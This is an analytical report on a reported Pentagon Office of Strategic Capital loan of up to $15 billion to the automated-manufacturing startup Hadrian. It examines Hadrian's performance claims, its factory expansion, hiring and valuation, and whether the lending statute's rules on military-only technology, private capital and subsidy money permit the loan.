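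Finally, aerospace customers want a record of each part, including the batch of metal it came from, the version of the drawing and the inspection results, so that if a bracket cracks in service, they can find the others made from the same batch. Small shops often keep these details in PDFs. Hadrian uses a program called Flow, which tracks each order, gives technicians step-by-step instructions and handles paperwork such as serial numbers and revised drawings. These are ordinary business software functions that don't require machine learning, which makes Flow more likely to work.

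### Why twenty brackets are harder than a million

Every new part needs a cutting program, a fixture and an inspection program. A cutting program that takes 90 minutes to write adds about five thousandths of a second of programming time per bracket if the factory makes a million, but four and a half minutes per bracket if it makes twenty. This is why carmakers automated long ago, while small aerospace shops still depend on people.

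A large production run also leaves room for mistakes. A carmaker can scrap hundreds of trial parts while it adjusts a process, then benefit from those adjustments for years. A shop filling an order for twenty parts has to get the first few right. It also has less to learn from, because the next order may call for a different shape and a different metal.

Tight tolerances add physical problems that a computer model of the part does not include. Saville lists heat, vibration and the buildup of metal chips among roughly 30 smaller problems that his software has to solve. Heat alone can ruin a part. A piece of aluminum 100 millimeters long grows by about 2.3 microns for each degree Celsius, so a five-degree rise during the afternoon would lengthen it by more than 11 microns.

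It is unclear how much of Hadrian's work is of this difficult kind. Rudansky and colleagues report that the plant in Torrance makes about 10,000 "unique parts" a month and that Hadrian has about 130 employees in total. If each part were a new design that took two hours to program, the programming alone would occupy about 125 full-time employees. The 10,000 parts are therefore probably individual pieces rather than separate designs, or mostly repeat orders. Power told Breaking Defense in 2024 that 80% of revenue came from production contracts lasting three to seven years, which also suggests that much of the work is repetitive.

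The proposed factories are more plausible because a plant that makes the same munitions parts for years should be easier to automate than a shop that makes twenty brackets one day and a valve the next. But Hadrian would also be less distinctive in this work, since other manufacturers know how to automate long production runs.

### The company's performance claims

Hadrian and Power have given many figures for how well the factories perform. The main ones are below.

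| Claim | Date | Compared with | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts made 10 times faster and at half the cost | August 2024 | Unnamed competitors | Breaking Defense |
| Machines running 75–80% of the time | August 2024 | About 30%, said to be usual in aerospace | Rudansky and colleagues |
| 80% of tasks automated | March 2025 | All of Hadrian's production tasks | TBPN Digest |
| Workers 10 times more productive | April 2025 | No stated baseline | House Oversight Committee |
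| Technicians trained in 30 days | April 2025 | 10 to 20 years for skilled workers | House Oversight Committee |

The speed claim looks too high even beside Hadrian's other numbers. The company says it delivers in one to three weeks, while a typical shop takes four to 16. That would make Hadrian four times faster on the quickest orders and about five times faster on the slowest. The job advertisement makes a weaker claim, "up to 10x faster and up to 2x cheaper", which could be true of one unusually favorable part.

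The cost claim is also hard to interpret. Hadrian has elsewhere described itself as 40% more efficient than existing suppliers. If that means 40% more output per dollar, its costs would be about 29% lower, not 50% lower. It is also unclear whether "cost" means the price customers pay or what Hadrian spends. A startup with a lot of investors' money can charge low prices for years without having low costs, so low prices alone would not show that automation saves money.

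Hadrian's claimed machine use of 75% to 80% is about two and a half times the industry figure of 30%. But in the same month, Hadrian told Breaking Defense that its workers get four times the uptime. Four times 30% would be 120%, which is impossible, so the company must have used a lower baseline for one of the claims.

The claim that workers are ten times more productive fits better with the staffing figures. In February 2024 Hadrian claimed that one person could look after five or six machines, whereas the industry needed two people for each machine. That is ten to twelve times as many machines per person. But this ratio may leave out programmers, inspectors and the software engineers who keep changing the system, and a fair comparison would count everyone the factory depends on.

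TBPN Digest gives two versions of the 80% figure: that Hadrian automates 80% of production tasks, and that people without expertise can do 80% of its processes while the rest still need specialists. These are different claims, because a task that a beginner can do with good instructions isn't automated. Power's interviews with Contrary Research support the second version, since he said Hadrian simplifies a job before automating any of it. He also said the company aims to automate 70% to 80% of a factory, because automating everything would take a decade.

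On the generous assumption that software removes 80% of the labor, a job that used to take 100 hours of work would still take 20, making workers five times as productive. To become ten times as productive, they would also have to do the remaining work in half the time. That is conceivable, but the 80% figure can't explain the tenfold claim by itself.

The training claim compares a newcomer who can run Hadrian's machines with a machinist who has mastered the trade. Power also testified that "100 percent" of the company's workforce was new to factories, but he was probably talking about technicians on the factory floor. In 2024 he said that experts still worked in operations leadership and stepped in when something went wrong, and Hadrian later advertised for inspection programmers with machine shop experience. Training a technician in 30 days is believable, but the number of experts a factory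 needs for every hundred technicians matters more, and Hadrian has not given that number.

Hadrian does not appear to have published its yield (the share of parts that pass inspection) or its record of on-time deliveries. Its figures for machine use come from its own statements and interviews, with no independent audit. robotics.press' *Hadrian* (March 2026), a short company profile and not a strong source, also noted that Hadrian had no publicly verified customer deployments, production certifications or operating data at scale.

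Defense companies often keep such data private, so its absence doesn't mean the factories perform badly. Customers have presumably seen more than the public has, and long production contracts suggest that some are satisfied. Still, the Pentagon could easily test the claims if Hadrian gave it yields, delivery dates and labor hours for a few hundred parts, along with the same figures from the parts' previous suppliers.

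### From single parts to whole factories

*The Future of American Production* describes three ways Hadrian sells its services. Customers can order parts, reserve a group of machines at one of Hadrian's plants or on their own site, or have Hadrian design and operate an entire factory for them. Hadrian launched the third service, which it calls factories-as-a-service, in July 2025.

The third form is closest to what the loan would reportedly pay for. Power told Breaking Defense that this form is meant for programs that are hard to scale up or need scarce workers. According to Hadrian's *What We Build*, the company builds each dedicated plant around the customer's parts and production goals. This should make automation easier, because Hadrian would know in advance what the factory had to make and could design the fixtures, programs and inspections around it. But a plant designed around one weapon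 may need a lot of work before it can make anything else.

The Navy's submarine-parts plant in Alabama is the main example so far. Defense Daily's *Hadrian Launches AI-Powered Maritime Industrial Base Factory, Starts with Sub Focus* describes the $2.4 billion partnership behind it as covering three factories. If so, the average is $800 million per factory, and the $1.25 billion for each of the proposed dozen looks less tight than it would if the $2.4 billion covered only the Alabama plant.

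Hadrian also wants to make more than parts. When it launched factories-as-a-service, it said it now covered everything "from raw material to finished products", including assemblies and complete systems. In January 2026, it announced a division for additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, and said Opus would run it too (Hadrian, 2026).

Assembly is a different problem from machining. A machined part is one piece of metal that a factory can measure against one design. A drone or missile also contains wiring, electronics and seals, and workers have to fit everything together and test the result. Small errors can add up. If ten parts in a row are each 0.1 millimeters too long, the assembly is a millimeter too long, even though every part may have passed inspection. Software can help by matching parts that fit together well, which is one use Los Alamos describes for its inspection system.

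People will probably do much of this work for some time. D2P Magazine reported that Hadrian partnered with Dirac, whose software, BuildOS, creates digital work instructions for assembly. These instructions make workers faster and easier to train, but don't replace them. In August 2026, Power said he planned to increase Hadrian's workforce from 700 to 2,000 within a year, according to Manufacturing Dive.

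Whole products also need parts that Hadrian doesn't make. Hadrian buys these from outside suppliers through its Atlas platform, and one late component could delay a drone even if Hadrian's own machines ran well. Most of Hadrian's performance claims date from before July 2025, when its main business was machining, so they are poor evidence of how quickly or cheaply it could assemble a weapon.

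## Can Hadrian grow fast enough?

Pentagon staff questioned whether Hadrian could expand and hire quickly enough, according to records that ProPublica reviewed. *Pentagon Weighs Loan of Up to $15 Billion to Hadrian Automation* and Raw Story both summarize ProPublica's article but mention these doubts only briefly. Neither says who wrote them, when, or whether the staff opposed the loan. The staff may have wanted to reject the loan, shrink it or attach conditions, or they may only have been listing risks, as loan reviewers normally do.

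It is also unclear what "quickly enough" means. The staff may have been judging Hadrian against its own proposed timetable, the military's needs or a repayment schedule, none of which is public.

The same office has faced similar doubts about another borrower. In November 2025 it made a conditional commitment to lend $80 million to ReElement, which refines rare earths. Staff later questioned whether ReElement could scale up its technology and whether its revenue projections were realistic, according to Hoodline's *Pentagon Power Play Over ReElement Loan Rattles White House in D.C* (2026), which retells a Bloomberg report. Some officials wanted to reconsider the loan, while White House advisers wanted to keep it. Hoodline is a weak source and mistakenly places the dispute in the Biden administration. But if its outline is right, doubts about a young company's ability to scale up can lead Pentagon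 officials to oppose its loan.

### Four plants in about six years

By July 2025, about five years after its founding, Hadrian had two plants in California and was preparing a third in Mesa, Arizona. The three cover roughly 600,000 square feet, according to 256 Today's *Inside Hadrian's $2.4 billion Factory 4*. Mesa accounts for 290,000 of that, leaving about 310,000 for California.

Mesa is the best evidence that Hadrian can move fast. The company signed a lease in July 2025 and had the plant in full operation by January 2026, according to Distill Intelligence's *Hadrian opens Factory 4 in Alabama*, a digest of company news. Six months is very quick for a $200 million factory. But "full operation" may not mean the plant had much work, because the same digest lists bringing in customers among future plans.

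Hadrian opened its fourth plant, in Cherokee, Alabama, on 20 March 2026. The plant is a big step up for the company. By 256 Today's own figures, it is less than four times as large as everything Hadrian had built before, although the newspaper says roughly seven times. Hadrian didn't have to construct the building, because the railcar maker FreightCar America had used the site until it moved production to Mexico in 2021, according to Yellowhammer News' *U.S. Reps. Aderholt, Rogers highlight years of effort and national urgency*. The local congressman, Robert Aderholt, said the conversion of the site was long in the making.

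The plant was not yet at full production when it opened in March. Business Alabama's *Hadrian opens new Navy submarine facility in the Shoals* estimates 18 to 24 months "from initiation to full-rate production". If that period began at the opening, the plant should reach its full rate between September 2027 and March 2028. ExecutiveGov's *Hadrian Opens Navy-Funded Advanced Shipbuilding Facility to Boost Submarine Production* reports that sustained operations should follow by the third year.

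| Site | Opened | Floor area (square feet) | Work | Known output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plants in California | Before July 2025 | About 310,000 | Precision parts | About 10,000 parts a month at Torrance |
| Mesa, Arizona | January 2026 | 290,000 | Defense manufacturing | None published, as far as is known |
| Cherokee, Alabama | March 2026 | 2.2 million | Submarine parts and assemblies | None published, as far as is known |

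Hadrian has already missed one expansion target. In July 2025 it planned to add four or five facilities over the next year, according to Sourcery. By August 2026 it had added two, Mesa and Cherokee, or three on a generous count that includes the machines it runs inside a Lockheed Martin missile plant. But Cherokee is so large that Hadrian may have added more floor space than it intended. The missed target only moderately supports the staff's doubts.

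The company also has a lot to build before it starts on another dozen factories. The Navy expects two more plants, and the Army is paying for one in Texarkana, Texas. Faisal reports that Hadrian plans a million-square-foot research plant in the San Francisco Bay Area. Power wants teams in Australia, Asia and Europe by the end of 2026 to make parts for NATO, according to The Next Web's *A defence startup that builds AI factories just raised $1.37bn* (2026).

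Nobody has published a list of sites, so some of these projects may be among the dozen in the loan proposal. If they are all separate, Hadrian would have to build or equip sixteen plants, after opening four in its first six years.

### What the Navy and the Army are paying for

The Navy's commitment of up to $900 million is Hadrian's largest known award. The money comes from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 tax and spending law. The award pays for "non-recurring engineering across three facilities", according to Defense One's *Navy bets $900M on automated factories to boost submarine production* (2026). Non-recurring engineering is the one-time work of preparing to make something, such as designing the production line, the fixtures and the inspection programs. It doesn't include the price of each part afterward. The award therefore helps Hadrian prepare to make submarine parts, but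 does not by itself guarantee years of orders.

The $2.4 billion, made up of the Navy's money and $1.5 billion in private capital, more likely covers three facilities than the Alabama plant alone, since that fits the contract language that Defense One quotes. Breaking Defense (2026) describes it as the money behind three facilities, of which Alabama is the first. So does the body of Hadrian's press release (2026), as quoted in RedState's *Secy of the Navy John Phelan Spearheads the First Golden Fleet* (2026). American Machinist's *Hadrian Opens Alabama Sub Plant* treats the whole sum as the cost of the Alabama plant, and the headline of Hadrian's release gives the same impression.

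RedState's excerpt also says that one of the three will be a foundry for castings and forgings. The foundry will test Hadrian differently, because the month of training that prepares a worker to run a milling machine doesn't teach them to pour metal.

The Navy's $900 million depends on Hadrian's performance. John Phelan, then the Navy secretary, said at the opening that Hadrian's $1.5 billion "comes in first" and that the Navy's money follows, "grounded in demonstrated performance". SeaWaves also quoted him as saying that the Navy was "done with free money". This arrangement is sensible because, if Hadrian can't build the plant, it will lose its investors' money before it loses much of the Navy's. However, the tests that Hadrian must pass before each payment do not appear to be public. The only milestones in press accounts are the dates for full-rate production and sustained operations.

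It is also unclear whether Hadrian has found its $1.5 billion. According to 256 Today, the company had raised a total of $625 million from investors when the plant opened, so even if it had spent none of that, it would have needed at least $875 million more. The August funding round brought in $1.37 billion. Evertiq's *Hadrian raises $1.4 billion to build automated factories in US* (2026), which draws on the company's press release, says the money will support new factories. But The Next Web says the equity won't fund the factories themselves, and that Hadrian was arranging a separate line of credit for them.

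If the dozen factories include the Navy's two remaining plants, the proposed Pentagon loan could replace the private money that Phelan said would come first.

The Army award is much smaller, a March 2026 contract worth up to $80 million to expand advanced manufacturing. Its initial phase includes setting up the Texarkana plant, according to Manufacturing Dive. Robotics Press' *Hadrian Lands $980M in Defense Contracts, But the Hard Work Starts Now* places the work at the Army's Red River depot. Manufacturing Dive does not say how much of the $80 million the Army has guaranteed or when the plant must open. The full amount would cover only 40% of the cost of a plant like Mesa, so the Army is either buying something smaller or expecting someone else to contribute.

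Hadrian's agreement with Lockheed Martin may be its most relevant deal for munitions. According to Manufacturing Dive, Hadrian is to install its equipment at Lockheed's plant in Grand Prairie, Texas, and speed up production of parts for PAC-3 MSE and THAAD interceptors. The Pentagon wants far more of both missiles. The agreement is better evidence than a general promise to help with munitions, but Manufacturing Dive does not say which parts Hadrian will make or whether those parts are holding up production.

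Hadrian's munitions business still looks young. The company announced a vice president of munitions, Wallis Laughrey, only after unveiling the Alabama plant, according to OODA Loop's *Hadrian Adds Veteran Security and Defense Leaders*. His experience should help, but he would have little time to build a team before the company took on a dozen factories.

### Revenue and valuation

Hadrian's size is hard to judge from its revenue because the public figures are poor. Its revenue was $3 million in 2023. A figure of $30 million now circulates online, including in a hostile Substack post by Leah, which calls it the company's "last reported revenue" but gives no date or source.

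The $30 million figure may simply be the 2023 figure of $3 million multiplied by ten, since Sourcery reported in July 2025 that Hadrian had grown tenfold in the year since its previous funding round. This is a guess, because Sourcery does not say what grew tenfold, and if it was revenue, the starting point may not have been the 2023 figure. The $30 million could also be accurate and come from another source. Either way, it is not a reliable measure of Hadrian's current revenue, especially since the Navy and Army contracts came later.

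Private companies rarely have to publish their accounts, and The Next Web reports that Power does not plan to take Hadrian public before 2029. The Pentagon can ask for audited accounts before it lends, but outsiders may have to wait years to see them.

There is better information about what investors have paid:

- In July 2025 Hadrian raised $260 million, led by Founders Fund and Lux Capital. It also got a loan facility for factory expansion, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Hadrian Raises $260 Million to Launch AI-Powered Factory in Arizona Next Year*. 1789 Capital was among the new investors.
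- In January 2026 a round led by T. Rowe Price valued the company at $1.6 billion, according to Robotics Press.
- In August 2026 investors put in another $1.37 billion, at a valuation of $7.87 billion.

Hadrian's valuation rose nearly fivefold in seven months, but some of the increase is the new cash. If the $7.87 billion valuation includes the $1.37 billion in new cash, investors valued the existing business at $6.5 billion, about four times the January figure.

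Between those two rounds, Hadrian opened Mesa and Cherokee and won both military contracts. But investors were also investing heavily in the whole industry. The Next Web counts about $35 billion of private investment in defense startups in the first half of 2026, the most on record for six months, and warns that such surges can lead to a correction. The valuation is therefore decent evidence that Hadrian can raise money, but much weaker evidence that it can find and train thousands of workers.

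### The workers

Hadrian had 382 employees in February 2026, according to Robotics Press, and 700 in August, according to Manufacturing Dive. Robotics Press is not a strong source, but if both numbers are right, its workforce grew by 83% in six months, a net gain of about 53 people a month.

Power's target of 2,000 employees by August 2027 is ambitious but not absurd. Hadrian would need to add a net 1,300 people in a year, or about 108 a month, which is twice its recent pace. In percentage terms, that would be slightly slower than its recent growth.

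The Alabama plant alone could use up most of those workers. The U.S. Navy expects it to create up to 1,000 jobs, more than the whole company had in August. Suppose Hadrian fills all of them from the 1,300 new people. It would have only 300 left for the foundry, the third Navy plant, Texarkana, the research plant and the offices abroad. (Some of the 700 probably work in Alabama already, which would ease the squeeze.)

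A dozen more plants the size of the Alabama one would need up to 12,000 people. How long it would take to hire them depends heavily on the kind of growth one assumes:

- If Hadrian kept adding 108 people a month, it would need more than nine years.
- If it kept growing by the same percentage as in Power's plan, it would go from 2,000 employees to 14,000 in about 22 months.
- If each new plant needed only 500 people, 108 a month would be enough to staff all twelve in under five years.

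The 22-month figure is the most optimistic and the least likely. Doubling takes 400 hires at a company of 400 but 7,000 at a company of 7,000, and the industry already has hundreds of thousands of open jobs. The slow figure is probably too pessimistic, since a company with $15 billion would presumably hire more recruiters and open plants in several states at once.

Hadrian says it can train a technician in 30 days, which would help with most of these jobs, but specialists are harder to find. If one worker in ten has to be an experienced programmer, inspector or maintenance engineer, twelve plants of 1,000 people would need 1,200 specialists, far more than Hadrian's entire workforce in August. The real share could be higher or lower, and Hadrian could give the Pentagon the figure for its existing plants. That figure would be one of the most useful in the application, because software that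 removes the need for machinists does little good if each plant has to wait for inspectors.

Managers may be even scarcer. Each new plant needs people who have opened one before, and Hadrian has opened only four. If it sent its best managers to a dozen new sites, the Alabama plant could slow down just as it was supposed to reach full production.

### Twelve factories at $1.25 billion each

The reported loan would provide $1.25 billion per factory if Hadrian and its partners split it evenly. The table compares that with the cost of Hadrian's recent plants.

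| Comparison | Cost | $1.25 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Mesa | $200 million | 6.3 |
| Average Navy plant, if $2.4 billion covers three | $800 million | 1.6 |
| Alabama, if it takes the whole $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion | 0.5 |

If the $2.4 billion covers three plants, as seems likely, the money looks sufficient, because each new factory would have about 56% more than the Navy average per plant. That average may understate the cost of a new site, since the Alabama site came with a huge building and the next one might not. It may also hide large cost differences between plants, since a foundry and a machining plant need different equipment.

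Hadrian spent about $690 per square foot on its Mesa plant. At that rate, $1.25 billion would pay for a plant of 1.8 million square feet. The full $15 billion would pay for nearly 22 million square feet, which is equivalent to 75 Mesa plants and more than seven times all the space Hadrian has now. Munitions and drone factories could cost much more per square foot, so these figures give only a rough idea of the program's possible size.

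Time seems to limit Hadrian more than money does. In the year after July 2025, Hadrian opened two full plants. At that rate, a dozen would take six years, and the last would need up to two more years to reach full production. If Hadrian could open four or five a year, as it planned to in 2025, the dozen would take about three years. Lockheed's agreement to raise PAC-3 production runs for seven years, so factories that opened in 2029 could still contribute to it, but they would not help with a shortage in 2027.

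The best test of Hadrian's ability to grow will be its Alabama plant, where it has to turn a very large building into a working factory and hire up to 1,000 people. If the schedule holds, the results will be known by March 2028. If the Pentagon approves the full loan in early 2027, it will do so at least half a year before the plant is due to reach its full rate. By then, it could still learn a good deal from the plant's hiring and first deliveries.

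### What Hadrian can say in reply

Hadrian's reported comment on the ProPublica article addressed who would receive the loan but not hiring. Still, the company has a reasonable case.

Hadrian can point out that it was a small parts maker two years ago, and that it has since equipped one plant in about six months, opened another that nearly quintupled its floor space, and almost doubled its staff in half a year. Few manufacturers grow this fast. A forecast based only on Hadrian's first four years would have badly underestimated its growth in the next two.

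Hadrian can also argue that it missed its 2025 target because it lacked money, which the loan would fix. This is probably partly true, since a company that had raised $625 million in total could not have paid for many more plants like Mesa while also preparing Alabama. With enough cash, it could order machines for several plants at once, lease buildings before it needed them and train workers at one site for the next. If staff judged the company only on what it did with much less money, they may have been too cautious. But even with the loan, Hadrian would need time to find the specialists, and its suppliers would have to deliver many more machines than usual.

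Hadrian should also make fewer mistakes on its eighth plant than on its second if it uses much the same machines and software everywhere. The benefit would be smaller if one plant makes drones, another casts metal and a third makes submarine valves.

The consortium may be Hadrian's strongest argument. If the loan is for a group of manufacturers, the partners could bring their own managers, workers and buildings, and Hadrian would not have to hire nearly 12,000 people. The staff should then assess the whole group, because a calculation based on Hadrian's headcount alone would be too harsh.

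This deserves only limited weight because Hadrian has not publicly named the partners, and they would be recruiting from the same short supply of skilled workers. Hadrian's public statements about its financing also call for some caution. In June 2026 the company denied a report that it was discussing a $1 billion funding round, according to PYMNTS's *AI Factory Startup Hadrian Denies Reported $1 Billion Funding Round* (2026). Six weeks later it announced that it had raised $1.37 billion. The denial may have been accurate when Hadrian made it, or true of some detail in the report, but a denial from Hadrian doesn't rule out a similar deal.

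Partnering with established manufacturers would also bring a technical problem, because their plants probably have too many different machines. Power avoids modernizing old factories for this reason. Hadrian could instead do what it does at Lockheed's plant in Grand Prairie, where it installs its own machines and leaves the rest of the factory alone. If that has raised the output of interceptor parts, Lockheed could tell the Pentagon by how much.

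## Does the law allow a loan like this?

The law probably allows the loan, though much depends on how generously one reads it. The statute sets no maximum for a single loan, and its ban on purely military technology is less strict than most news reports suggest. The rules on private capital and on repayment from government contracts have had much less attention and look harder for Hadrian to meet. The tightest limit may be the money Congress has set aside to cover the cost of such loans.

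### Who lends and who decides

The Pentagon created the Office of Strategic Capital in December 2022 because new technologies often need long-term financing to get from the laboratory to full-scale production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Strategic Capital* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. A year later, Congress gave the office the power to lend as a pilot program. That power expires on 1 October 2028, but loans made before then would continue.

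PolicyRisk's *§149 Office of Strategic Capital* reproduces the current statute. A borrower can be a company, a joint venture or a "strategic alliance" of several companies, so the law would allow a loan to a consortium like the one Hadrian describes. The money has to go to a technology in one of 34 categories, including solar power and quantum computing. Hadrian's factories would almost certainly qualify under "advanced manufacturing", although munitions are not on the list.

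The office's director has to choose borrowers using criteria that include three things:

1. How far the investment supports national security or the economy.
2. How likely the loan is to let the project go ahead sooner.
3. Whether the investment is creditworthy.

The second criterion is fairly easy to meet, because a loan can speed up a project that private investors would have paid for eventually. The third gives some legal weight to the Pentagon staff's doubts about hiring, since a company that grows too slowly may not earn enough to repay. But the statute sets no minimum standard for any of the three, so the director has a lot of discretion.

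The director, David Lorch, has held the job since November 2025 and also advises Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, according to his official Department of War biography, *David Lorch*. (The administration now uses "Department of War" as a second name for the Defense Department.) Lorch came from Cerberus Capital Management, a private investment firm, where as a managing director he invested in companies whose technology could make supply chains more secure. Earlier he spent twelve years at Kohlberg & Company, another private equity firm.

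Feinberg co-founded Cerberus. He says he gave up his interests in the firm before he entered government, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that is critical of the arrangement. Another former Cerberus executive runs the Pentagon's new Economic Defense Unit, which Responsible Statecraft reports is hiring investors and bankers to put $200 billion into American companies. A small group of former colleagues therefore has great influence over this kind of deal. That is a reason for an outside check on their decisions, but it isn't evidence that they have any interest in Hadrian. *Pentagon Weighs Loan of Up to $15 Billion to Hadrian Automation* does not name Cerberus among the investors in the company's August funding round.

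Lorch could not release the money without approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In July 2025, for example, OMB released $150 million for a direct loan (OMB, 2025). The public record doesn't name the borrower, but the amount matches the loan Lorch's office made to the rare-earth company MP Materials.

Congress does not vote on individual loans. The Pentagon has to notify the defense committees within 30 days after it makes one, so lawmakers might not learn of a loan to Hadrian until a month after it is signed.

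### The ban on purely military technology

The statute bars loans for "a technology that solely has defense applications". The older official text on govinfo has the same wording, so the December 2025 amendments did not change it.

On the permissive reading, the technology is Hadrian's system of software, robots and machine tools. Its applications are not solely military, because it can cut a valve for an airliner as easily as a part for a missile. The Pentagon document that says the factories could switch to commercial work supports this reading. So does the Office of Strategic Capital's *Notice of Funding Availability* (2024), which invited the first applications for direct loans and describes the law as covering technologies with "existing or forecasted" commercial applications. If a forecast is enough, Hadrian would not need any commercial customers when it signed.

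Under the strict reading, eligibility depends on what the factories would make. No airline or carmaker buys munitions or parts for nuclear submarines. *DoD Office of Strategic Capital Begins Its Direct Lending Efforts* (2024), a post on the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts, says an investment "must have both a defense and a commercial application". That test, applied to each factory, would probably exclude one that made only interceptor parts, even if it could later be converted to commercial work.

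The wording favors the permissive reading. Congress wrote "technology" where it could have written "factory" or "product", and "solely" where it could have written "mainly". But the strict reading makes better sense of why the rule exists. Almost any factory could make something else, given enough time and money, so a rule that accepted the mere possibility would exclude very little. (It might still exclude a loan to develop a missile warhead.)

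Converting one of Hadrian's dedicated plants could also be slow and expensive, since a plant designed for missile parts might need new fixtures, programs and inspections before it could make anything for an airline. The Pentagon document would be much stronger evidence if it listed commercial products, likely buyers and the cost of switching, but the published accounts of it include none of these.

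The office already seems to follow the permissive reading. Dewey writes that loans to companies with few commercial uses have expanded dramatically in Trump's second term, and his examples include the drone makers Neros and Performance Drone Works (PDW). The office's willingness to make these loans doesn't prove they are legal. The plan would be much easier to defend legally if several of the dozen factories had commercial customers from the start.

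### Private capital and government customers

When the office makes a direct loan, the statute also requires at least 80% of the capital for "the specific technology to be funded" to come from non-federal sources. If that technology is the dozen factories, the rule would block the reported plan. A $15 billion loan could be at most a fifth of the total, so the project would need $75 billion. Private investors or other non-federal sources would have to provide $60 billion of that, nearly twice what all defense startups raised in the first half of 2026.

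The rule would be just as strict if applied to Hadrian as a company. Hadrian had raised $625 million from investors by March 2026 and another $1.37 billion in August, about $2 billion in total. If that were all its non-federal capital, the rule would allow roughly $500 million of federal money, and the Navy's commitment of up to $900 million already exceeds that. The non-federal capital must also be in place "as of the time of the investment", so the office could not count private money it hoped the loan would attract later.

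The Office of Strategic Capital reads the rule far more loosely. In its notice, it applied the 80% to all the capital invested in an industry and wrote that it generally did not expect the rule to restrict individual projects. Private investors provide most of the capital in American manufacturing, so a loan to Hadrian would easily comply under this reading.

A recent deal suggests that the office still takes this view. In November 2026 it agreed to lend $150 million to LeoLabs, which uses radar to track objects in space, and co-investors were to match the loan dollar for dollar, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital Signs $150 Million Conditional Loan With LeoLabs* (2026). Federal money would make up half of the new capital, well above the 20% that a project-by-project rule would allow.

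The office's reading looks strained because "specific technology" is an odd way to describe a whole industry. A middle reading is that the phrase means automated machining in general, whoever does it. Congress has amended the statute twice since the office published its notice and did not correct the office's reading. Lawmakers may have accepted it or not noticed it.

The other rule concerns who will repay the loan. Applicants under the 2024 notice had to answer two "threshold questions": whether the federal government would be the only user of what they planned to make, and whether most of the repayment would depend on federal money such as grants or contracts.

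These questions are meant to stop the government from disguising purchases as loans. Suppose the Pentagon lends Hadrian $1 billion for a factory and then pays it $1 billion extra for parts, which Hadrian uses to repay the loan. The government has in effect bought the factory, but Congress had to budget only for the loan's expected cost. Former officials raised nearly the same concern about Hadrian.

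Hadrian might get past the first question, because allied countries also buy American missiles and the company wants to make parts for NATO. The second is harder, since the federal government is effectively its only major customer. Hadrian could argue that a sale to Lockheed Martin is a private sale, but much of Lockheed's missile revenue comes from the Pentagon. Commercial members of a consortium would help if they promised to buy a large share of the output.

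It is unclear how much these questions matter now. They come from the 2024 spending law that paid for the office's first loans, and the larger sums Congress provided in 2025 may not carry the same conditions. Even in 2024, the office and OMB were to weigh all of an applicant's answers together, so a "yes" might not have ruled a company out. If the questions still apply, they are a more serious obstacle for Hadrian than the ban on purely military technology.

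### Who could enforce the rules

Most of the people who could stop an unlawful loan would have to act before it was signed. Lorch could refuse it, Pentagon lawyers could advise against it, and OMB could withhold the money.

In December 2025 Congress added a clause under which every loan agreement the director signs is "conclusively presumed" to comply with the statute. Unlike an ordinary presumption, a conclusive one cannot be overturned by evidence. If Hadrian had a signed agreement, a court would probably have to treat the loan as lawful under this statute, even with proof that all twelve factories made only missile parts.

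Such a clause makes sense because banks and investors will hesitate to put money into a factory if a court might cancel its largest loan five years later. But the clause makes the strict readings of the military and private-capital rules much less useful to the loan's opponents.

The protection covers only compliance with this statute, so a plaintiff might still argue that the Pentagon broke a spending law. It also applies only to signed loan agreements, and a conditional commitment may not count as one. Any plaintiff would still need the right to sue. American courts generally don't let people challenge federal spending just because they pay taxes, so the best-placed plaintiff would probably be a rival manufacturer whose application the office had turned down.

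Congress could change the rules or refuse the office more money. Democrats will control both houses from January, but President Trump could veto a bill blocking the loan, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each house. Denying new money is easier because it only requires Congress not to act.

### From open applications to seeking out deals

The office's first direct loans were small. Under the 2024 notice, about ten companies could borrow $10 million to $150 million each, from a total of $984 million. The largest loan available was a hundredth of the amount reported for Hadrian. More than 200 companies applied, requesting a total of $8.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service.

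Applicants had to show they were eligible before the office invited them to submit a full application. ProPublica reported in its earlier investigation of the loan to Vulcan Elements that this process was thorough but slow. The office's program for venture capital funds was no easier. A partner at Mare Liberum called the vetting "extremely onerous" and said his firm's legal bills were more than six figures, according to Mathews (2026) in *The Pentagon is committing $150M to a maritime-tech VC fund*.

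Under the Trump administration, the office's lending authority grew from about $1 billion to $200 billion, and its leaders began to look for deals themselves. "We're not going to wait for people to apply to us," one former official told ProPublica. People who had worked with the office said its new leaders relied more on their personal networks to find companies.

Seeking out companies is lawful in itself. The statute directs the office to use investment strategies "proven in the commercial sector", and investment firms look for deals all the time. Each borrower must submit an application, but the director decides what it must contain, so a company could agree on the outline of a deal first and fill in the forms afterward.

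The drawback is that the office has less to compare. Staff with 200 applications can check whether another manufacturer would make the same parts for less, but with one proposal from a company the leaders already know, they can only judge whether it is good enough. If the White House is right that Hadrian approached the Pentagon, nobody had to recruit the company, but there may still have been no competition.

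The office also publishes less about its priorities than it used to. It released investment strategies for fiscal 2024 and 2025 but had not released one for 2026 by May, so outsiders can't check whether automated factories were already a priority when Hadrian made its proposal. The office still takes some open applications. In August 2026 it invited investment funds that lend to companies to apply for financing, according to the Department of War's *Office of Strategic Capital Posts Application for National Security Fund Finance Program*.

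### How much money the office really has

The $200 billion is the most the office may lend under the 2025 tax and spending law. The Congressional Research Service divides that amount into two halves. Up to $100 billion is for critical minerals and related industries, and Congress provided $500 million to cover the expected cost of those loans. The other $100 billion is for the technologies on the statute's list, and Congress provided $1 billion to cover the cost of those loans. The total provided is $1.5 billion, but the Foundation for American Innovation reported $1 billion, probably because it left out the $500 million for minerals loans.

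Hadrian would have to borrow from the second half. A $15 billion loan would use only 15% of the lending authority there, but the $1 billion Congress provided for credit subsidy across the whole category is a much tighter limit. Even if the office had spent none of that money, it would cover the loan only if the expected cost was below about 6.7% of the amount lent.

The office has already promised loans to semiconductor, drone and space companies, and those loans presumably draw on the same $1 billion. It received another $97.8 million for fiscal 2026 to support up to $4.4 billion of lending, but that would make little difference to a loan of this size. The Pentagon would need to judge Hadrian a fairly safe borrower, lend it less, or get more money from Congress.

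The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, includes $20 billion in mandatory funding for the lending program, plus $216 million through the ordinary annual spending process. The $20 billion is more than 13 times the subsidy money in the 2025 law, and Bloomberg Government describes it as coming on top of that money. If the office could use all of it for credit subsidies, it could afford the loan to Hadrian even if it expected to lose half the money it lent.

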